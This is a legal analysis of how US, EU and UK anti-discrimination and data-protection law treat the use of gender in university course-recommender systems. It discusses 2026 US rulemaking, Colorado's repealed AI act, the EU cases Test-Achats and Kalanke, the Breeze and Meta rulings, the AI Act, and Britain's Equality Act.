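Title VI doesn't cover sex, so these rules leave the Title IX counselling regulation untouched. But the administration's agenda, released on 3 July 2026, includes giving up disparate-impact theory in civil rights enforcement and defining "sex" under Title IX as exclusively male or female, according to *Administration Unveils Plans for Multiple Rulemakings, Civil Rights Overhaul* from NAICU, an association of private colleges. By that month the Supreme Court had also upheld state laws that bar transgender women and girls from female sports teams, as Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) reports. Neither development addresses how a university should handle a gender field in a recommender, but together they make it less likely that federal officials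 would object to a field with only two values.

The rule of 23 July 2026, the most revealing for course advice, rescinded 1979 guidelines on discrimination in vocational education, including their sections on counselling. The government wrote the guidelines when men made up 87.3% of students in trade and industrial programmes and women made up 84.7% of those in occupational home economics. The Department of Education now objects that the guidelines treated such gaps as proof of discrimination, when the gaps might reflect students' own informed choices.

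This is the legal version of the old argument between Holland and Prediger. The department has a point that a gap in enrolment doesn't identify its cause, but the objection doesn't apply to section 106.36, which requires schools to look for the cause rather than presume one. However, a department that doubts whether disparities mean anything may not press schools hard to look.

In a memorandum of 29 July 2025, the Attorney General also warned recipients of federal money that preferences based on protected characteristics, including sex, are generally unlawful, and that neutral criteria can be too if an institution chooses them as proxies to favour a group. The memorandum described its recommended practices as non-binding, but an institution that ignores it risks an investigation and the loss of its funding. The warning about proxies could apply to a recommender trained with a penalty to raise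 women's rates, a kind of design Kim would often defend. The California School Boards Association's *Department of Energy proposes changes to Title IX rules* describes a 2025 proposal to delete the affirmative action provision in that department's Title IX regulations, which the department considers unnecessary. Schools had used the provision to bring women into science and engineering.

For now, a university faces a greater risk of federal enforcement if it adds gender to a recommender to help women than if it leaves in place a gap produced by a model that doesn't use gender. This reflects enforcement priorities as of late 2026, which a later administration could reverse. Title IX itself has not changed. The new priorities do not protect a model that uses gender and lowers women's recommendations, because it intentionally treats women differently.

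### Colorado's exemption and its repeal

Colorado came closest to writing a fairness correction into law. Its 2024 artificial intelligence act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required developers and users of certain systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It exempted systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A tool built only to bring more women into programming might have qualified. A general recommender that used gender as an input probably would not have, because expanding the pool is not its sole purpose, and a recommender that showed women fewer courses certainly would not have.

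The act never took effect in that form. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, challenged it in federal court on 9 April 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* sets out its two equal protection arguments. The government argued that the act compelled companies to distort their models' outputs by race and sex, because it made them liable for disparate impact, and that it authorised them to discriminate, because it exempted efforts to redress past discrimination.

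The first argument assumes that an unadjusted prediction is the true one. In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination*, an official complained of laws that "force AI models to produce false results". That complaint applies to a rule that demands equal rates when the records are sound, but not to correcting a gender-blind model that underrates women by 0.2, because the correction makes the result less false. The second argument is more serious, because *Hogan* requires evidence of the discrimination being redressed and the exemption didn't.

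No ruling settled either point. Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement and that the judge approved the arrangement within hours. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination among the provisions removed. The new definitions also omit the exemption.

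The remaining requirements are mostly about notice and review. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to automated systems that materially influence decisions about access to education, jobs and other listed areas. An organisation must tell people before using such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days. On request, it must also let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the act.

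Many course recommenders will fall outside the act, which excludes classroom personalisation, product recommendations, and routine student support that doesn't materially influence a covered decision. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A list of suggested electives is probably exempt. A score that decides who gets one of 40 places in advanced programming is probably covered, and a woman turned away could learn which categories of data the system used. She would have to bring any complaint about the use of gender under ordinary discrimination law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and users can't shift responsibility for such claims to each other by contract.

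Illinois and Texas differ on whether a discriminatory effect is enough to make the use of an AI system unlawful. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating by sex or other protected attributes, including when they select people for training or apprenticeships. A Texas law that took effect the same day forbids AI systems developed or deployed with intent to discriminate, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. An employer's training recommender that rarely suggested technical courses to women could therefore break the Illinois law but not the Texas one.

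For public universities in some states, bans on sex preferences may matter more than any law about AI. California's Proposition 209, approved by voters in 1996, forbids the state to discriminate against, or give preferential treatment to, anyone on the basis of sex in public education. Michigan and Washington have similar bans. A California state university that added 0.4 to women's predicted grades to make up for unequal schooling would almost certainly be giving a preference. If it added gender as an input because its model without gender had underrated women by a measured amount, it could argue that no woman was getting more than her record predicted, but the text of the ban would favor a man who lost his recommendation as a result.

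## What European Union and British law allow

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted accuracy as a reason for a risk tool to consider gender, but a court in the European Union probably would not. EU law lets an organisation defend indirect discrimination, the European term for disparate impact, by showing that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The ban on direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, has only a few narrow exceptions. An organisation generally can't defend direct sex discrimination by showing that its generalisation about women or men is true.

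As under *Manhart*, a recommender that uses gender directly discriminates in both versions of the programming course, against some men in one and some women in the other.

### True statistics and insurance prices

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), usually called *Test-Achats*. A 2004 directive, a type of EU law that member states write into their own law, required insurers to stop charging women and men different prices. It also let governments keep an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance, and a consumer organisation challenged it. The Court struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012.

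Every government and EU institution that took part had defended the exception. Advocate General Juliane Kokott (2010), who advised the Court in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, sided with the consumers. She accepted that women live longer on average, and that insurers have to judge risk by group because they can't foresee what will happen to one customer. But insurers may use only the groups the law allows. She argued that nobody would let a health insurer set prices by skin colour, even if the risk of skin cancer varies with it. She thought sex deserved the same protection, because people have no influence over it and, unlike age, it does not change naturally over a lifetime.

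Outside positive action, Kokott would allow direct sex discrimination only where it is certain that relevant differences between women and men make it necessary. A statistical link between sex and life expectancy doesn't provide that certainty, because work, diet, smoking and other factors also affect how long people live. Insurers find sex easier to record than habits, but she did not accept that as a reason to use sex as "a kind of substitute criterion".

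That phrase describes gender well when the whole gap in programming grades comes from earlier experience, which the university could ask about. Kokott's argument is harder to accept where nobody can find the underlying cause. She didn't show that habits explain the whole difference in life expectancy, and an insurer that can't measure the rest or price by sex will overcharge either men or women.

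The Court's reasoning was narrower. The directive was based on the assumption that women and men are in comparable situations when they buy insurance, so an exception with no end date worked against its purpose. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that accurate statistics can never justify direct discrimination, but it offers little help to anyone defending a model that uses gender as an input. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) compare a positive weight for a protected attribute to a "mechanical thumb" on the scale. They expect courts to reject such a weight, even if it makes the scores more accurate, unless the attribute is causally connected to the outcome.

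Under the surviving rule, as set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), using sex in the calculation must not lead to different premiums for individuals. Pope and Sydnor's averaging method would satisfy a rule worded this way, but an aware model would not.

### Where the directives stop

*Test-Achats* doesn't apply directly to courses, because the 2004 directive excludes education. EU law prohibits race discrimination in more settings than it does sex discrimination.

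| Setting | Sex | Race or ethnic origin |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, vocational training and vocational guidance | 2006 directive | 2000 directive |
| Other education | National law only | 2000 directive |
| Goods and services, including online services | 2004 directive, except education and the content of media and advertising | 2000 directive |

The gap for sex is probably smaller than it looks. In *Gravier* (1985) and *Blaizot* (1988), two cases about fees for foreign students, the Court counted any course that prepares people for an occupation as vocational training, including most university studies. If the term means the same in the 2006 directive, the directive covers a university programming course and advice about whether to take it. It might not cover an evening class that people take for pleasure.

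A commercial platform could argue that it sells education and so falls outside the 2004 directive. But if its courses prepare people for jobs, the 2006 directive applies, in the private sector as well as the public.

National law can fill the remaining gap. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) quotes the Dutch Equal Treatment Act, which bans discrimination in "educational or careers guidance", a phrase that closely describes a course recommender. Other member states word their laws differently, so a company that runs one recommender across Europe has to check each country's rules.

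### Encouragement and automatic preference

EU law lets member states permit positive action, meaning measures that help a disadvantaged group catch up, but doesn't oblige them to. Positive action can offer a legal basis for using gender to compensate for earlier disadvantage, but not for using it just to make recommendations more accurate. The Court of Justice has set the limits of positive action mostly in cases about public-sector jobs.

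In *Kalanke* (1995), the city of Bremen had two equally qualified candidates for a post as section manager. It chose the woman because its rule automatically favoured women in a tie if they were underrepresented at that pay level. The Court rejected the rule because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". Two years later, in *Marschall*, the Court accepted a German state's rule that also favoured women in a tie but included a saving clause, which allowed the employer to choose a man for reasons specific to him.

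In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court struck down a Swedish rule that let universities appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Together, the three cases allow a preference between equally qualified candidates if someone assesses each candidate individually, and forbid a preference that is automatic or outweighs merit.

The Court has been less strict about training. In *Badeck* (2000), it let the German state of Hesse reserve at least half of its training places for women in occupations where women were underrepresented. The places led to qualifications rather than directly to jobs, and men could also train elsewhere.

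A university may not raise every woman's predicted grade by a fixed amount and use the results to fill 40 places in advanced programming. A woman with a 2.8 could displace a man with a 3.1, as in *Abrahamsson*, without anyone considering, as *Marschall* requires, whether his circumstances deserve an exception.

The answer is less clear when the recommender only suggests courses and places are unlimited. Each student has a separate list, so showing programming to a woman takes nothing off a man's. That resembles outreach, which the Court generally accepts, more than an appointment. But the man with the same record still doesn't see the course, and the weight is still automatic. A court would probably be more willing to accept an extra suggestion for women in subjects few of them take than a permanent weight in every score.

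Weerts and colleagues suggest a design that stays closer to the case law. The system treats two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05, and prefers the under-represented group only within that band. Someone must also have real power to make exceptions. The width of the band is hard to choose. Individual grades in the programming course vary by about 0.8 around the prediction, so the model can't reliably distinguish a student with a predicted grade of 2.95 from one with 3.05. But it can hardly distinguish 2.7 from 3.1 either, and with a band that wide, gender would decide most outcomes.

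A measure must also be proportionate. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic posts for women for a limited period in 2019. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found this too blunt. It approved a later version that applied only in disciplines where women were less than 35% of the staff. A recommender that favoured women in every subject, including those where they are already the majority, would have the same fault as the first plan.

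No form of positive action covers a gender weight that makes a recommender less likely to suggest a course to women when few women take it. A university would have to defend that weight on the grounds that it makes recommendations more accurate, and *Test-Achats* makes this defence difficult.

### When a correction is not a preference

Weerts and colleagues argue about EU law much as Kim does about American law. They say that treating a fairness correction as positive action makes sense only if the uncorrected system is neutral, which it often isn't. Removing an unfair advantage, such as the one biased marking gives men, prevents discrimination, so the university should not have to meet the strict tests for preferences.

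The Dutch equality body reached a similar conclusion about race and dating. Breeze, a dating app that shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, suspected that its recommender showed dark-skinned people less often than light-skinned people, and in 2023 it asked the equality body whether it could adjust the algorithm. Because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity, the equality body assessed the problem as indirect discrimination. Breeze had offered no justification for the disparity, so the equality body told the company it had to act. A correction didn't count as positive discrimination because it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one.

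The decision is encouraging for anyone who wants to fix a recommender, but it is advisory, and De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without a statistical analysis. Breeze might have been able to justify its original algorithm if no workable alternative would have harmed dark-skinned users less.

If a university re-marks scripts from the programming course and finds a marking bias of 0.4, it could restore the lost marks in its training records. The model would then predict from the mathematics grade alone and treat women and men identically. This looks like the safest fairness correction under European law, because it uses gender only to correct those records. The university needs the re-marking because it can't prove the bias from the grades alone. A penalty that forces equal recommendation rates could overcorrect and become a preference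 for one gender.

An error in the predictions is harder to fix. In the version where women do better than men with the same mathematics grade, the blind model underrates women by 0.2. Legal scholars have argued that unequal accuracy can be discrimination, though there is little case law. If they are right, the university risks indirect discrimination against women by leaving gender out, but adding it risks direct discrimination against men.

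Giving women's records more weight in training would keep the scoring rule the same for everyone, but it would achieve little here. Counting each woman twice would raise every student's prediction by about 0.07, cutting the error for women from 0.2 to 0.13 but increasing the error for men from 0.2 to 0.27. As with a training penalty, any change to a woman's prediction would also change the prediction for a man with the same mathematics grade, so the university would again need a direct measure of what the women do better.

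### Facebook's job adverts

Two equality bodies have ruled on gender in a large commercial recommender. In February 2025, the Dutch Institute decided that Meta had discriminated indirectly in how Facebook chose who saw job adverts. Facebook had shown adverts for receptionists and primary school teachers mainly to women, and those for mechanics mainly to men. The Institute treated the advertising platform as a service, which brought it within Dutch equality law.

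According to KVIA, an American broadcaster, the Institute found that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and said the company must revise it. The burden of proof matters for universities because once someone shows a clear skew in the recommendations, the operator has to explain it, which is difficult without records of what the system showed each user.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same finding of indirect sex discrimination on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to act, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta disputed the decision. Neither body's ruling binds Meta as a court judgment would.

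These cases count against a course recommender that learns from past enrolments and shows programming mainly to men. A platform can't defend the skew simply by pointing out that men have clicked on such courses more often. It could still try to justify it, for instance by showing that the lists follow what each student has asked for, as Bied and colleagues partly found for French job seekers. A recommender that produced the same lists using gender as an input would be harder to defend, because the law doesn't allow that kind of justification for direct discrimination.

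### Holding the data and using it

A university needs gender data to find any of these problems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the use of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories, listed in a note to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*, include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not gender. European universities can therefore audit a recommender for gender bias more easily than for racial bias.

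Under the ordinary rules, which still apply to gender, a university needs a legal basis for using it, must state its purpose, and may use no more data than that purpose requires. In *Mousse* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a French rail company did not need to know whether customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets. A university using gender as a feature would face a similar challenge if gender barely improved its predictions, as Yu and colleagues found for dropout. Using gender data in an audit is easier to justify, because the audit can't work without them.

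#### Which recommenders count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems intended to:

- decide admission or assign people to institutions;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assess what level of education a person should receive or will be able to access;
- detect cheating in tests.

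The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* is the source for the first use, and slides from Media & Learning (2026) quote the others. A system that decides who may enter an advanced programme is very likely high-risk. It is less certain whether a system that only suggests electives is too. If it uses students' grades to steer what they study next, it seems to fit the second use, but a developer could reply that the examiners evaluated the learning and the recommender only uses the marks they gave.

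Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so a recommender can still be high-risk if an advisor makes the final choice. The AI Act exempts some minor uses, but not systems that profile people, and predicting a student's grades from personal data is profiling.

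These duties were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that an amendment published on 24 July 2026 moved the date for education and employment systems to 2 December 2027. From that date, providers must look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to correct them. The Act doesn't specify how, which Ceccon and colleagues criticise as a source of legal uncertainty.

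#### Why permission to correct is not permission to score

The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widened the permission to use special categories of data to counter bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The article specifically mentions the risk that a system's outputs will influence its later inputs, as happens when a recommender learns from enrolments it has encouraged. For systems that are not high-risk, the article permits this use of data but does not require it.

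The organisation may use the data only if it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The organisation must limit re-use and access, may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Under these rules, a university could use students' ethnicity to test or retrain a recommender. But a model that takes ethnicity as an input needs it for each new student for as long as the model runs. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data when the correction is done, though a developer might call it continuous correction.

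The university doesn't need Article 4a to process gender data, but equality law limits how it may use that data. Data law determines whether the university may hold or process the information, but not whether it may treat a man and a woman with the same record differently. A recommender could therefore comply fully with the GDPR and the AI Act and still discriminate directly.

### Britain's Equality Act

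Britain has left the EU, but the Equality Act 2010 makes the same basic distinction and has no general defence of justification for direct sex discrimination. The Act explicitly bars universities from discriminating in how they provide education or give access to a benefit, facility or service, which includes a recommender on a student portal. The content of the curriculum is exempt, so a student can't use the Act to challenge what a programming course teaches, but the exemption doesn't cover choosing which students hear about the course. The Act's rules on services place similar limits on commercial platforms.

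British judges rejected the accuracy argument in a case about race. In the *Roma Rights* case (2004), immigration officers at Prague airport had questioned Roma travellers more closely than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum in Britain. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this was direct discrimination. Lady Hale explained that the law protects individuals from assumptions about their group even when those assumptions are often true.

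In 1989 the House of Lords held that Birmingham council had committed sex discrimination by providing fewer grammar school places for girls than for boys, which meant girls needed higher marks to get in. Nobody had to prove that grammar schools were better, because the council had denied girls a choice that they valued. The ruling is relevant if a university argues that a missing suggestion does no real harm. A recommender that shows a programming course to men with a 2.8 but to women only with a 3.2 sets unequal marks in a similar way, though a student who doesn't see the course can still enrol.

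#### More room for positive action

Section 158 of the Act lets an organisation act if it reasonably thinks that a group suffers a disadvantage connected to a protected characteristic, has different needs, or takes part in an activity at a disproportionately low rate. The action must be a proportionate way of helping the group overcome the disadvantage, meeting its needs or encouraging it to take part. A university where few women study programming could use this section to invite women to a taster class or add the course to their recommendation lists.

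The section doesn't require a case-by-case assessment like the one in *Marschall*. In *R (Z) v Hackney* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld a charity's policy of letting its homes almost exclusively to Orthodox Jewish families. The court accepted a general rule because the rule was proportionate and addressed a serious disadvantage. A gender weight that raises women's scores might therefore be lawful in Britain even where EU law would prohibit it.

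Proportionality would still be hard to show. The university would have to explain why an invitation or an open preparatory class wouldn't do as well, and show that the weight works. The studies of adjusted recommendations give little reason to expect a large effect on enrolment. Section 158 also can't justify lowering women's scores in a subject where they are scarce.

Recruitment and promotion have a stricter rule. Under section 159, an employer may prefer an under-represented group only between candidates who are equally qualified, and may not have a policy of always doing so. Cheshire Police lost a case in 2019 after treating 127 applicants who had passed an interview as equally good and then favouring some of them because of protected characteristics. The tribunal didn't believe that so many people were equal, so a recruitment tool with a wide tie-break band could fail for the same reason.

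#### Checking, and what "sex" means

Public universities must also consider how their policies affect equality between women and men. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A university that buys a recommender can't rely only on the seller's assurance that it is fair.

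The check became more complicated in April 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *For Women Scotland* that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. A student record may instead contain the gender the student identifies with, and an audit based on that field will place some transgender students in a different group from the one the Act uses. The Act protects these students separately under gender reassignment, so a student whose predicted grade falls when she changes the gender on her record could also bring a claim on that ground.

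British data law treats gender much as the GDPR does. For ethnicity, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, but this permission explicitly excludes using the data for decisions about a particular person.
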